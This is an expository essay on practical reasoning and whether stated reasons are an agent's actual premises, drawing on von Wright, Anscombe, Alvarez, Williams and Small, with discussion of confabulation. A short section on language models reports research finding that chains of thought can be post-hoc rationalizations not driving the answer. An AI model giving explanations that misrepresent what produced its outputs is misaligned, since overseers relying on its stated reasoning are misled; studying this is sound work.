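# First-person and third-person practical inference, and whether an agent's stated reasons are its actual premises

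## What does it mean to ask whether a stated reason is an agent's premise?

Practical inference is reasoning from an end, and considerations about how to reach it, to an action or an intention to act. When people say why they did something, listeners usually take the answer as a report of the reasoning that led to the act. But speakers may also be piecing together an explanation of their own behavior, much as a bystander might. The modern philosophical discussion of this difference goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe's book *Intention* (1957) and Donald Davidson's paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963). Psychologists have since run experiments on how people explain their choices, and AI researchers now ask similar questions about the explanations that language models write.

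The following example adds some detail to one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A woman vacuums her flat early in the morning. When a friend asks why she is doing it so early, she says that she won't have time later. Her answer is sensible, and it is true that she will be out all evening.

Perhaps she saw that the floor needed cleaning and that her evening was full, and switched on the machine for that reason. Her answer then gives an operative premise, a consideration from which she actually reasoned to what she did.

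But perhaps she knew all this about her evening and thought it a good reason, yet acted because she thought the noise would annoy her inconsiderate neighbour. Her answer still fits the act, and anyone would accept it, but it played no part in why she acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that someone can believe she has both reasons and act on only one of them. Davidson made this possibility central to his argument that reasons are causes.

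Or suppose that she started half asleep and, by the time her friend asks, cannot recall thinking about anything. She glances at the calendar on the fridge, sees the evening's appointments and concludes that they must have been her reason. If she did have them in mind when she started, she has named an operative premise, but she inferred it from a calendar that her friend could have read just as well.

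The calendar case shows that we can ask both whether an agent reasoned from a stated reason and how the agent can tell. The second question hardly matters for predicting when the woman will next vacuum. It matters a good deal for whether agents have privileged access to their reasons, meaning a source of information that an equally informed outsider lacks, because correct answers alone would not establish that agents have such a source.

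### Premises, conclusions and practical reasoning

A premise is something a reasoner takes as a ground, a conclusion is what the reasoner reaches on that ground, and an inference is the step between them. *Reasons for Action and Practical Reasoning* (Alvarez, 2010) describes reasoning in roughly this way, as taking certain statements as premises and arriving at a conclusion based on them. "The evening is full" supports vacuuming in the morning whether or not anybody has thought of it, but it is the woman's premise only if she based her action on it. She probably had other premises too, since a full evening supports vacuuming now only if the floor needs doing today. A stated reason is therefore usually one of several premises, and a speaker who leaves the others unsaid has made no mistake.

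Practical reasoning settles what to do, while theoretical reasoning settles what to believe. Alvarez gives the example of someone whose doctor has recommended relaxing activities to lower her blood pressure. She finds skiing relaxing, so she goes skiing. She has an end and has worked out a means to it. A person who goes skiing simply because it is healthy and fun also has a reason but, on Alvarez's view, has done no practical reasoning, since there was nothing to calculate. One might draw that line elsewhere. With either skier, a listener can still doubt whether the reason she gives is the one she acted on.

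Philosophers disagree about whether practical reasoning concludes in a belief about what one ought to do, an intention, or the action itself. Wallace and Kiesewetter (2024) set out these three views in *Practical Reason* and add that all parties should accept that practical reason includes some capacity to change our intentions. That claim is enough to make sense of asking what a given action was based on.

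It is hard to tell whether a stated reason was an agent's premise, partly because the premises of practical reasoning rarely dictate one action. Alvarez considers someone choosing between walking to work and cycling. Both are cheap and good exercise, but cycling is faster and walking is more relaxing. If she walks, she can cite the exercise and the relaxation, and if she cycles, the exercise and the speed. An onlooker who knows these facts could seemingly supply a fitting reason for either choice after seeing her make it. The fit between a reason and an action is therefore weak evidence that the agent acted on that reason.

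An onlooker can also reason about the agent beforehand. If the woman wants a clean floor today and believes that she can manage it only this morning, her friend may infer that she will vacuum this morning. The friend is reasoning from the woman's wants and beliefs to a statement about her. The Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright called this third-person practical inference and distinguished it from the first-person kind that an agent carries out in acting. People can take the onlooker's position towards themselves too. Singh, in *Anscombe on Acting for Reasons*, explains Anscombe's view with a speaker who announces that he will go for a run. If someone asks him why, he is making a prediction if he offers evidence that he will run, such as that he always runs on Tuesdays, but expressing an intention if he offers what he takes to be a reason to run.

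### Normative, motivating and explanatory reasons

The question is difficult partly because people use the word "reason" for at least three things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines a corrupt Chancellor, the British finance minister, who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason for it, because it counts in favour of the tax whether or not the Chancellor has considered it. She introduces the tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. That is her motivating reason, the consideration in the light of which she acts. The fact that she is corrupt is an explanatory reason. It helps to explain why she introduced the tax, but she did not reason from it.

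If the Chancellor correctly tells Parliament that the tax will reduce obesity, she has stated a good normative reason for it. Her critics could check that claim against the health statistics and still not know why she introduced the tax.

The three can also coincide. For an honest Chancellor, the fall in obesity might favour the tax, motivate her and explain what she did. Alvarez (2009), in *How many kinds of reasons?*, therefore argues that the labels mark roles, and that the same fact can play any of them. She also gives examples of reasons that explain what someone does without motivating it. Fred gives money to charity because he is generous, but he does not take his generosity to favour giving. Angie misses a party because she forgot about it, and she has no motivating reason for missing it.

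On Alvarez's account, a motivating reason serves as a premise in the agent's reasoning, explicit or implicit, if there was any reasoning. Asking whether a stated reason is the agent's premise is therefore asking about motivating reasons, but it is easy to answer with a reason of another kind, especially when beliefs are involved. Alvarez imagines a man with paranoid delusions who goes about incognito. He would say he does so because MI5, the British security service, is following him, while his doctor would say he does so because he believes that MI5 is following him. The doctor's explanation is correct, but the man's premise is that MI5 is following him, and he gives no thought to his own state of mind. If he did reason from the fact that he has this belief, he would probably see a psychiatrist.

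An agent can act on a false premise. Othello kills Desdemona on the ground that she has been unfaithful, but she has been faithful. Some philosophers say that his reason was a false proposition. Others, including Alvarez, hold that reasons must be facts and that Othello had only an apparent reason. On either view, her supposed infidelity is the consideration that moved him. If he cited it, he would report his premise correctly even though he was wrong about Desdemona.

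### Sincerity, accuracy and confabulation

A person who gives a false account of her reasons need not be lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying as telling another person something one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. The statement need not actually be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story "The Wall", a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. By chance the comrade is there, so the prisoner's statement is true, but he has still lied. Bernard Williams's *Truth and Truthfulness* likewise treats Accuracy and Sincerity as separate virtues, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews.

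Statements about one's own reasons can also be honest but false, or dishonest but true. If the woman with the vacuum cleaner knows that she acted from spite and says that she has no time later, she lies. If she acted from spite but honestly thinks she acted because her evening was full, she says the same false thing without lying. If she wrongly believes that she acted from spite and cites her full evening to hide it, she is like Sartre's prisoner, who told the truth while trying to deceive. And if both considerations moved her and she mentions only the respectable one, she has stated an operative premise but may still have misled her friend. Evidence that a speaker is honest therefore does not settle whether her account is right.

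Philosophers and psychologists call a sincere but faulty account confabulation. The word also has a clinical use, for patients with memory disorders. In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) describes Henry, who has frontal brain damage and says he has been married for four months, when he has been married for thirty years. Asked how he can then have four children, he replies that they are adopted. They are not, but he does not intend to deceive; he is filling a gap with something plausible. Bortolotti's main interest is in healthy people who do something similar when they explain their attitudes and choices.

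Some definitions require a confabulated account to be false. Bortolotti prefers to call it ill-grounded, meaning that the relevant evidence does not support it, because a person who lacks that evidence may still give a true account by accident. By this standard, the woman who consulted her calendar is a borderline case. If the calendar is decent evidence of what she had in mind, she has made an ordinary inference about herself. If she would have said the same thing whatever had moved her, she has confabulated, and her account is true only by luck.

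Bortolotti sharpens the distinctions with three imagined shoppers, based on a well-known 1977 experiment. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and claims to have chosen it because it was the brightest. Sylvia believed that it was the brightest and chose it for that reason, so she is right about her reason, though wrong about the stockings. Roberto chose it because of its position, without realising this, and his explanation is a confabulation. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she hears the question as a request to justify her choice, not to report what caused it, so she cites a feature that usually makes one pair better than another. Her justification is still poor, since the pairs do not differ. All three shoppers give the same answer, so the answer alone cannot distinguish their cases.

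Bortolotti allows that the position of the stockings may have made them seem brighter to Sylvia. If so, her operative premise was that they were brighter, and their position explains why she accepted it. Her report would then be accurate, but it would omit the influence of position, which an outsider might most want to know about.

*Confabulation*, a post on a philosophy website, shows how such an influence can do harm in hiring. A member of a selection panel recommends Tim over Arya and says that Tim is more confident and has more relevant experience, though Arya is his equal in both. The preference actually came from negative associations that Arya's ethnicity and appearance set off without the panel member's awareness. The stated explanation is sincere, and it makes the bias harder to detect. But the bias is not a secret premise, because the panel member did not reason from Arya's ethnicity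 to the recommendation. A stated reason can therefore fail to be the agent's premise without concealing another one.

### Text before an act and text after it

A language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. It estimates how likely each possible next word or word fragment is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. A chain of thought is the text that such a model writes as reasoning before it answers or acts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes "reasoning" systems that generate and compare several answers in their chain of thought before producing a final one.

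Because each word a model writes depends on the words before it, a chain of thought can help cause the answer that follows, and one can ask whether it did. An explanation written after the answer cannot have caused it, but one can ask whether the explanation correctly describes what did, and whether it draws on anything an outside observer would lack.

Even when a model writes its reasoning before its answer, the reasoning may not have produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) found that a model's final answer could be read from its internal activity before it had written any reasoning, and that altering this activity could change the answer. Researchers sometimes create such a situation on purpose. *Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) examines a procedure in which they give a model a question and a fixed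 answer, and the model writes reasoning that leads from one to the other.

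## How does first-person practical inference differ from third-person?

Von Wright introduced the two kinds of inference in "Practical Inference", a 1963 paper published in Spanish as *Inferencia práctica* (2008). Aristotle had noticed that reasoning about what to do can end in an action. In one of his examples, a man who accepts that one should taste everything sweet, and sees that the thing before him is sweet, must taste it at once if he can and nothing stops him. Von Wright thought that later logicians had ignored or misread this kind of reasoning. His paper leaves Aristotle's general rules aside and deals with the necessary means to an end.

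His main example is a hut that is too cold to live in. Somebody wants to make it habitable, and it will not be habitable unless somebody heats it, so somebody must heat it. Von Wright fills in the people in two ways:

| | Third-person form | First-person form |
|---|---|---|
| First premise | A wants to make the hut habitable. | I want to make the hut habitable. |
| Second premise | Unless A heats the hut, it will not be habitable. | Unless I heat the hut, it will not be habitable. |
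| Conclusion | So A must heat the hut. | So I must heat the hut. |

Both forms require that the person who has the end is also the person who must act. If A wants the hut to be habitable and it will stay cold unless B heats it, it does not follow that B must heat it, since B may not care about the hut. It also does not follow that A must get B to heat it, since B might do so unprompted. That conclusion requires the stronger premise that the hut will not be habitable unless A gets B to heat it.

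On paper the two forms differ in little more than a pronoun. Von Wright nevertheless thought that they were inferences of radically different kinds.

### What A must do without knowing it

Suppose A wants to make the hut habitable but has never thought of heating it. She blames a broken window and is mending it, although the hut will stay uninhabitable until she heats it. Von Wright holds that the third-person inference is still valid. "A must heat the hut" means that A will not get something she wants unless she heats the hut, and that follows from the premises whatever she knows or believes. He calls this an objective practical necessity.

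This reading also answers the standard objection that nobody can derive a norm from facts alone. The conclusion means only that A won't get something she wants unless she does the act, though it may sound like an instruction to her. Someone who thought her plans for the hut foolish could accept it.

It does not follow that A will heat the hut. Von Wright therefore says that third-person inference is really theoretical, since it leads an onlooker to a conclusion about A but doesn't lead anyone to act.

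Von Wright also used third-person inferences to explain actions. In *'Good' and 'Must'*, a chapter of his book *The Varieties of Goodness* (1963), we see a man running down a street and learn that he is running to catch a train. We may still wonder why he did not take a taxi. Von Wright regards the explanation as complete once we learn that there were no taxis and that the man would have missed the train unless he ran.

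The explanation is complete only if the man knew that he had to run. If he had lost track of the time and was running away from a dog, he would still want to catch the train and need to run to catch it, but that would not explain why he was running.

### What happens when A reasons for herself

Only the agent can carry out a first-person inference, so she has to know or believe the second premise. The woman mending the window makes no first-person inference to heating the hut, even if the hut needs heating. But the belief need not be true. Weinberger (1998), in *On the Idea of Practical Inference*, cites von Wright's later remark that if I wrongly believe the second premise, the conclusion is still valid for me. Von Wright considered this a peculiarity of the first-person form.

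Von Wright also thinks that the two forms have different sorts of things as premises. In the third-person form the premises are propositions about a person, namely that A has a certain end and that a certain act is necessary for it. The conclusion is another proposition about her. In the first-person form the premises are A's want and her state of knowledge or belief, and the conclusion is something she does. (Anscombe denied that wanting is a premise at all.)

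Propositions are what sentences express, but people can want things, believe things and act without putting any of it into words. *'Good' and 'Must'* illustrates this with a man walking to the station. He looks at his watch, realises that he will be late at walking pace, sees no taxi and starts to run. Von Wright calls this a first-person practical syllogism without words. The man might mutter "I want to be at the station in time", but such words are "decorations" and "frills". What matters is that he wants to be there, thinks that he must run and sets himself to do it.

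Von Wright speaks of setting oneself to act because he did not think the whole act could be the conclusion. If a man sets off, has a stroke and dies after a hundred yards, it would be odd to say he died before he had finished drawing his conclusion, because he drew it when he set off. Someone can also set himself to do something later. A man who wants to leave town by the day after tomorrow, and sees that he must finish some work tomorrow, may start turning down lunch invitations today.

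In the 1963 paper, von Wright resists saying that such a man has simply made a decision, because people normally decide between options, and a person who sees only one means to her end has nothing to choose between. But *'Good' and 'Must'* lists "the decision to act" among the essential parts of a first-person inference, so his view was not entirely settled. Philosophers still disagree about how practical reasoning ends. In *The Practicality of Practical Inference*, Small (2022) cites Michael Bratman and John Broome for the view that it ends in an intention, and Jonathan Dancy and Eric Wiland for the view that it ends in an action.

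In von Wright's picture, an agent's want moves her to act, and her grasp of what is necessary guides what she does. He calls the way these together determine her action "subjective practical necessity". The woman mending the window is under an objective necessity to heat the hut but not a subjective one. If she wrongly believed that only heating would help, the necessity would be subjective but not objective.

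### Does the act follow from the want and the belief?

Von Wright claims that if an agent wants an end and believes that a certain act is necessary for it, it follows logically that she will set herself to do that act. If she did not, he argues, we would have to say either that she did not really want the end or that she did not really think the act necessary.

He can deal with many apparent counterexamples. Someone who tries and fails, or is stopped, has still set herself to act. If she knows that she cannot yet do what is needed, she has to reason that she should first learn how. If the necessary act is unpleasant, she may give up the end. In *'Good' and 'Must'*, the man on his way to the station does nothing to hurry, perhaps because he finds running undignified. He still wants to arrive on time in the sense that he would be delighted if a god carried him there, but he no longer wants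 it as an end of his own action.

Von Wright treats weakness of will similarly. A reluctant agent may do what is necessary half-heartedly or force herself to do it. If her reluctance wins, he says, the inference collapses, and we can no longer say that she wants to bring the end about.

This last move seems too easy. If failing to act always shows that a person did not want the end, no case could count against the claim, which then looks like a rule for using the word "want". Von Wright more or less concedes this. He writes that to treat these inferences as conclusive is to "knit or tie together" the concepts of wanting an end, understanding a necessity and setting oneself to act. He defends this partly by appeal to ordinary usage, which does not clearly support him. People often say that a smoker wants to protect her health and knows that she must stop smoking, even though she has not tried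 to.

Anscombe's objection was more general. Small reports that much of Anscombe's reply to von Wright, written in 1974 and published in 1989, opposes the idea that logic compels people to draw inferences. In her view this idea confuses logic with psychology. Logic cannot force anyone to believe what follows from her beliefs, or to take the means she believes necessary to her ends. Someone can believe that all humans are mortal and that Socrates is human without concluding that Socrates is mortal, and that is no flaw in the argument. Similarly, if A wants the hut to be habitable, knows that only the stove will make it so and stays in bed, the fault seems to lie with A and not with the inference. Small considers Anscombe's point widely accepted today.

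Von Wright came to have doubts of his own. In later versions he wrote of what an agent intends and added premises to rule out awkward cases. Maranhão (2006), in *Von Wright e o Silogismo Prático como Método de Compreensão da Ação*, reconstructs the result roughly as follows:

- From now on, A intends to bring about a certain result at a certain time.
- From now on, A believes that she will not bring it about unless she does a certain act by a deadline.
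- A does not forget the deadline, and nothing prevents her from acting before it arrives.
- So, by the time she thinks the deadline has come, A sets herself to do the act.

Even this did not satisfy von Wright. In *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), he imagined a man who intends to kill a tyrant and has planned how to do it. The moment comes, nothing hinders him and he has not changed his mind, but he does not pull the trigger. Von Wright concluded that if we can imagine such a case, the action does not follow from the premises with logical necessity, and that "to insist that it does would be dogmatism" (quoted in Maranhão).

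Schumann replies in *Von Wright's theory of action and the "Logical Connection Argument"* that we cannot coherently imagine such a case. Suppose the man has the necessary skills, remembers his plan, faces no physical or psychological hindrance and knows that the time has come. If he still does nothing, Schumann says, we would take back our claim that he intended to kill the tyrant, because that is how we use the word "intention".

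According to Schumann, A. Melden had already argued that we cannot identify an intention without mentioning the intended action, whereas we can describe a spark without mentioning the explosion it causes. Melden concluded that intentions do not cause actions, though Davidson later claimed that they do. Frederick Stoutland answered Melden that even if we cannot describe an intention without mentioning the action, this does not mean the action will occur.

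Schumann is probably right that we would begin to doubt the man's intention, but we should hesitate to deny it altogether. Suppose he had bought a rifle and rented a room above the square. His intention explains why he did those things, and without it we could not explain them. It seems more natural to say that he did intend to shoot and that something in him failed at the last moment. Schumann could call that failure a psychological hindrance. But if every unexplained failure to act counts as a hindrance, the premise that nothing hindered him already guarantees the conclusion. Schumann also makes the weaker claim that someone who expresses an intention commits himself to acting on it when he can. That is easier to accept, but people do not always do what they commit themselves to.

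### From predicting an action to understanding it

After considering the assassin, von Wright held that a practical inference is logically conclusive only when the action has already happened and someone constructs the argument to explain or justify it. He developed this view in *On So-Called Practical Inference* (1972), where the first premise is that an agent intends something, the second is that he considers a certain action necessary for it, and the conclusion is that he proceeds to do it. A conclusive inference is a schema for understanding behaviour in light of the intentions and beliefs we assume the agent has. People can also use it to explain and predict.

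Von Wright compared the schema with the covering-law model, in which a scientist explains an event by deducing it from a law of nature and the circumstances. He thought practical inference had a similar role in the human sciences. Because the two patterns differ logically, he concluded that explaining an action differs in kind from explaining a natural event.

The new second premise changes the argument about the woman mending her window. The 1963 argument starts from the facts about the hut and concludes that she must heat it. The 1972 argument starts from what she considers necessary and concludes that she proceeds to mend the window. Both are third-person arguments about her, and both can be correct. The first establishes what she needs to do, but an onlooker who wants to know her operative premises needs the second, which makes sense of what she is doing.

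The retreat to past actions creates a difficulty, however. A valid argument cannot have true premises and a false conclusion. So, as Maranhão points out, if we take it as given that the agent acted, the argument is trivially valid and it is hard to see what the premises contribute. He builds on Norman Malcolm's suggestion that intelligibility ties the premises to the action. If A intends to cool the room, thinks she must open the window to do so and has every opportunity, we could not understand her failing to set about opening it.

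Maranhão gives the example of a detective who finds a man dead beneath an open window. The man may have fallen, someone may have thrown him out, or he may have jumped. The fall was his action only if he jumped. A note about his wife leaving him supports the view that he jumped, but the detective would reconsider on learning that someone had forged the note and that the man had witnessed a murder. For von Wright, seeing the fall as an action already means interpreting it in light of an intention.

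By the 1990s von Wright had gone further. Maranhão quotes him as saying that the only ground for the truth of such an explanation is the connection we make between the action and its reasons when we understand the action. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the woman who vacuums early only to annoy her neighbour, since her being busy that evening would make the vacuuming just as intelligible.

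### Is the first person essential?

In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams argued on different grounds that practical reasoning belongs to the agent. He was opposing the Kantian idea that anyone who reflects rationally on what to do must take an impartial standpoint. He allowed that reflection on facts does involve something like that standpoint. If I ask whether strontium is a metal, my question is about strontium. If I say "I wonder whether strontium is a metal", I come into the thought only as the person who has it. Likewise, "What should I think about this, on the evidence I have?" is a question about what anyone should think on that evidence.

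Practical deliberation, by contrast, is "in every case first-personal", and nobody else can naturally take the place of the "I". The action I decide on will be mine, and my desires and deliberation will be among its causes. Williams concluded that someone deliberating about what to do need not treat other people's conclusions as data or aim to bring everyone's deliberations into harmony. Thomas, in *The Ethical Philosophy of Bernard Williams* (2024), explains the contrast by noting that beliefs and reflection on them both aim at truth, while reflection on desires need not share an aim with the desires.

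In the hut example, a friend of A's can correctly infer that A must heat the hut, but that conclusion does not itself lead the friend to light the stove. If he does light it, he acts on an end of his own, even if only to please A. This agrees with von Wright's view that only first-person inference ends in action.

This report relies on Alan Thomas's summary of Barry Stroud's reply in *Practical reasoning, the first person and impartialism about reasons*. Stroud suggested that Williams's claim, in the only sense in which it is true, misrepresents the issue. The important point is that a practical conclusion may hold for anyone in general but have more or less support when applied to a particular person. Suppose that anyone who wants a warm hut has good reason to light the stove. If A has asthma and the stove smokes, that conclusion has less support in her case. Her friend can see this as well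 as she can, so the difference does not seem to give her deliberation any special standing.

Stroud's disagreement with Williams may be narrower than it sounds, because Thomas's 2024 book describes a 2011 paper by Stroud as a defence of Williams's thesis on independent grounds. Thomas develops Stroud's point into the view that practical reasoning is distinctive because it ends in an action. On that view, A and her friend differ in what their reasoning leads to, even if they know the same facts about stoves and asthma.

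Practical reasoning may be essentially first-personal without requiring the agent to think of herself as "I", as David Hunter argues in *Practical Reasoning and the First Person* (2017). For example, an agent might simply think that the hut is cold and that only the stove will warm it, and then light the stove.

### One sentence in either form

The sentence "I want the hut habitable" can therefore belong to either kind of inference. Suppose A mutters it as she reaches for the matches. If her reasoning starts from that want and ends in lighting the stove, her words accompany a first-person inference, which would have been the same if she had kept quiet.

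An hour later her friend asks why she lit the stove. "I wanted the hut habitable," she says, "and it wouldn't have been unless I lit it." *'Good' and 'Must'* classes such an answer as a third-person syllogism even though she says "I", because the speaker is "as it were viewing himself from the outside". Her friend could give the same explanation by changing "I" to "she".

Her answer may still be correct. If A lit the stove because she wanted the hut habitable and thought nothing else would make it so, her third-person explanation accurately reports the premises of her first-person inference. But she could have given the same answer if she had lit the stove to burn some letters and worked out afterwards why a sensible person would have lit it.

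Von Wright's classification is less convincing when the friend asks while A is still stacking the wood. He counts explanations of present actions as third-person too. But A is still acting on her want as she answers, and she may be both expressing it and explaining herself.

Other pronouns are also an unreliable guide to whether an inference is practical. Von Wright notes that people talking to themselves sometimes say "you", so A might urge herself on with "You want the hut habitable, so you must heat it", and then heat it. An inference can also use "I" throughout and lead to no action. In von Wright's 1963 paper, a man recognises that something is his duty, sees that he cannot do it unless he first does something else, concludes "I must do that" and does nothing. Von Wright says this man has reasoned theoretically about his own case.

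A might even reach the first premise as an onlooker would. She notices that she has spent three weekends mending the window and pricing stoves, and concludes that she must want the hut habitable. Williams says something similar about beliefs: "What do I think about this question?" can invite me to find out what I believe much as I might find out what someone else believes. If A then lights the stove because she wants the hut habitable, she can use the sentence "I want the hut habitable" first to state a conclusion about herself and then to express the want on which she acts.

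## Is wanting something one of the agent's premises?

Von Wright counted an agent's want among the premises of her reasoning, but Elizabeth Anscombe wrote in *Intention* (1957) that "I want" does not belong in the premises of practical reasoning, although the first premise must mention something the agent wants.

In her example, a farmer goes to the market in Hereford to buy a Jersey cow. It is natural to set out the farmer's reasoning like this:

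- I want a Jersey cow.
- The Hereford market has good ones.
- So I'll go there.

In Anscombe's view, the farmer's premise is that the Hereford market has good Jersey cows, and the conclusion is the farmer's going there. Anscombe accepts that the farmer wants a cow and that, without this want, learning about the market would not lead the farmer to go. She denies only that the want is one of the farmer's premises.

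### Ends and premises

Small's explanation is that what a fact supports doing depends on what the agent is after. The good cows at Hereford give someone who wants to buy one a reason to go, but someone who wanted to run the farm into the ground might stay away because the cows are good. The fact that the farmer wants a Jersey cow can also support different actions. If she is trying to save money and knows she gives in easily, she may take it as a reason to avoid markets altogether. So adding her want to the list of facts does not settle what she should conclude. We would still need to know her end, and adding a further fact about what she wants would raise the same problem.

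We have to specify the end to tell which action the premises support. But in a later essay, which Small quotes, Anscombe writes that "the specification of the end is not in the same position as a premise". In Small's layout, buying a Jersey cow is the farmer's objective, the fact about the market is her premise, and going there is her conclusion.

The agent's end also determines which facts become premises. Alvarez cites Anscombe's example of someone who works out that the contents of a bottle are poisonous to humans. The next fact he needs is that his victim is human if he is planning a murder, or that he himself is human if he is planning suicide. The reasoning about the bottle is the same in both cases, and neither needs a premise about what he wants.

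Alvarez also argues that the premises of practical reasoning show what the agent sees as good about the action. Wanting to do something does not usually make it look good to the agent. She wants to do it because she already sees some good in it. If the farmer thinks that Jersey milk is unusually rich, that may well be a premise.

This fits Anscombe's claim that it makes sense to keep asking someone what she wants a thing for only until she gives a "desirability characterisation", a description of what makes it attractive to her. A premise can therefore mention something wanted without mentioning that anybody wants it.

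Small's argument seems safer than Alvarez's, which depends on the idea that people want things because they see some good in them. A person with a sudden urge to kick a bucket may see nothing good in kicking it, and Small's argument still works in her case.

On Alvarez's account, some premises describe what is good about the thing wanted, some concern ways of getting it, and others give background, such as that the road is flooded. "I want a Jersey cow" is none of these. It states the goal for which the farmer reasons and acts, and Alvarez thinks this is why it looks like a first premise.

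### When a want is one of the facts

A want can still be a premise in unusual cases. In one such case, which Anscombe credits to Anselm Müller, a person who wants to kill her parents consults a psychiatrist about it. According to Small, Anscombe says that this want is among the facts of the case, much like a symptom she might report to a doctor. She makes the appointment because she wants to get rid of the trouble, not because she wants to kill her parents.

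In a milder example from Alvarez, someone notices that she constantly wants to eat chocolate, thinks this must be a symptom of a bodily disorder, and decides to see a doctor. Her end is to be healthy, and her craving is part of her reason for going.

These cases suggest testing whether a want is a premise by asking whether the agent would have what she was after if the want simply disappeared. The psychiatrist's patient would, so her want is a premise. The farmer's want instead gives the end of her action. If a pill cured her of wanting a Jersey cow, she would lose interest in going to Hereford, but she would not have got what she set out to get.

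The test also helps when an agent satisfies a want in order to be rid of it. Suppose a smoker lights a cigarette because a craving is keeping her from her work. If she would have been just as happy with a pill that removed the craving, she was treating it as an inconvenient fact about herself and not as her end, even though she did exactly what she craved. Someone who was looking forward to the cigarette would turn the pill down. Many smokers probably want both the relief and the cigarette, and for them the craving is both an inconvenient fact and an end.

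### The same considerations in two uses

In *Intention*, Anscombe held that practical reasoning differs in form from reasoning towards a truth. By the 1970s she had come to think that the considerations and their logical relations are the same in both, and that the main difference is in what people use them for. Small sets out her example, which concerns certain substances that plants feed on. A theorist and a gardener can use the same two conditional statements in opposite directions:

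| | Theorist | Gardener |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | The substances are in the soil. | Aim: spectacular plant growth. |
| First step | If they are in the soil, the plants will feed on them. | If the plants feed on them, there will be spectacular growth. |
| Second step | If the plants feed on them, there will be spectacular growth. | If they are in the soil, the plants will feed on them. |
| Conclusion | She believes that there will be spectacular growth. | She puts the substances in the soil. |

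The gardener does not reason from the fact that she wants something, just as the theorist does not reason from the fact that she believes something. *Action and Necessity* (Wee 2024) quotes Anscombe as saying that we should keep wanting, intending and believing out of the description of an inference, so Anscombe is not treating wants as a special case.

Wee thinks that the parallel breaks down. If the gardener's reasoning were an argument for the truth of its conclusion, it would commit the fallacy of affirming the consequent. Suppose we know that plants would grow spectacularly if they fed on these substances, and that they have grown spectacularly. We cannot conclude that they fed on the substances, since good weather may have been responsible. Yet it seems perfectly reasonable for the gardener to start from the growth she wants and feed the plants to get it. Wee concludes that practical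 reasoning must have its own standard of validity, and that the aim of acting changes the content of the premises.

Anscombe can reply that the gardener is putting the substances in the soil, not trying to show that they are there. Her reasoning is good because, once she has put them there, it follows by the theorist's argument that she will get the growth she wants. This reply does not need a second kind of logic, but it leaves open how the gardener should choose if several fertilisers would work.

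### Means that are sufficient but not necessary

In Anscombe's best-known example of such a choice, a man reasons that Vitamin X is good for all men over 60, that pigs' tripes are full of it, that he is a man over 60, and that there are some pigs' tripes in front of him. So he eats some. None of his premises is that he wants to be healthy.

His premises do not prove that he will eat the tripe, or that he must. As Small points out, he may be a vegetarian, or full, or the tripe may belong to somebody else. Even if nothing counts against eating it, he could take a vitamin pill instead, so eating the tripe is a sufficient means to his end but not a necessary one. Von Wright's example avoids this difficulty because nobody could make the hut habitable without heating it.

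One way to close the gap is to give the man a more exact end, such as getting his vitamins in the tastiest way possible, which only tripe will achieve. Small replies that he may have no such end, and may have taken the tripe rather than a pill for no particular reason. Small also thinks this proposal gets things backwards, because a necessary means is useless unless it is at least part of a sufficient one. Starting the car is pointless if the garage door won't open. Alvarez likewise calls von Wright's and John Broome's accounts "hopelessly restricted", since at best they cover only reasoning about necessary means.

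Anthony Kenny tried to solve the problem in 1966 with what he called a logic of satisfactoriness. Its rules are meant to keep us from passing from a plan that satisfies our desires to one that does not, just as ordinary rules of inference keep us from passing from truths to a falsehood. Kenny obtained his rules by reversing the ordinary ones. If B follows from A in ordinary logic, then someone who aims at B may infer A as a plan. For example, hugging Fred entails hugging someone, so a person who aims to hug someone may settle on hugging Fred. Similarly, eating this tripe, together with the fact that it contains Vitamin X, entails getting some Vitamin X, so the man who aims to get Vitamin X may settle on eating the tripe.

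Small reports three objections that Anscombe made to this logic:

- It excludes means that are necessary but not sufficient. I cannot drive to work without starting the engine, but starting the engine does not guarantee that I will drive to work. Kenny's rules therefore do not let me reason from driving to work to starting the engine.
- It allows irrelevant additions. Driving to work while singing entails driving to work, so someone who aims to drive to work may infer that plan, although the singing does nothing to get her there.
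- It is unnecessary. If the new logic is only the old one in reverse, we can make do with one logic and two ways of using it.

Kenny answered the first objection by saying that a plan consisting only of starting the engine would not get anyone to work, so it rightly does not follow in his logic. Small builds on this by saying that we may infer a necessary means only along with the other steps that, together with it, would be enough to achieve the end. That seems right, and it considerably weakens Anscombe's complaint.

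The second objection is harder to answer. Kenny pointed out that his rules permit the singing without requiring it, and that anyone who would rather not sing can make silence one of her aims. But someone who did sing would still not be doing it in order to get to work. Small concludes that satisfactoriness captures only part of what makes reasoning practical.

Kenny eventually accepted the third. In a 1989 book, he wrote that practical and theoretical reasoning rely on the same logical truths but use different patterns of inference.

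### Small on "I can"

Small thinks Anscombe should have moved further from Kenny, because she still treated the gardener's premises as ordinary conditionals of the form "if this, then that". Singing on the way to work is a sufficient condition of going to work, but it is not a means of getting there. For Small, the premises of practical reasoning must be about means that the agent herself can take, and they have the form "I can do this by doing that".

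Small uses an example from Anton Ford to show that knowledge of a means can be useless to the person who has it. In it, someone has to disarm a bomb. She knows that cutting the wire between the detonator and the explosive would do it, but she can't tell which wire that is. Until she can think "I can disarm it by cutting this one", she has nothing to act on. Similarly, Small says, the knowledge that Will Small can do something by a certain means is no use to anybody in acting, even to him, unless he knows that he himself can do it. He concludes that the first person is internal to practical reasoning, and that no neutral set of premises is available to both the gardener and the theorist.

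If Small is right, even Anscombe's version of the Jersey cow example needs correcting. The farmer's premise would be that she can get a good Jersey cow by going to Hereford. The fact that the market there has them would make this premise true, but would not itself be a premise. "I want a Jersey cow" would still not be a premise either.

Small also claims that I can do one thing by means of another only if I believe that I can. This is doubtful, because it seems natural to say that the farmer can get a good cow at Hereford even if she has never heard of the market. Small would say only that she could if she knew about it. But his main point does not depend on this claim, because nobody can choose a means without recognising it as open to her.

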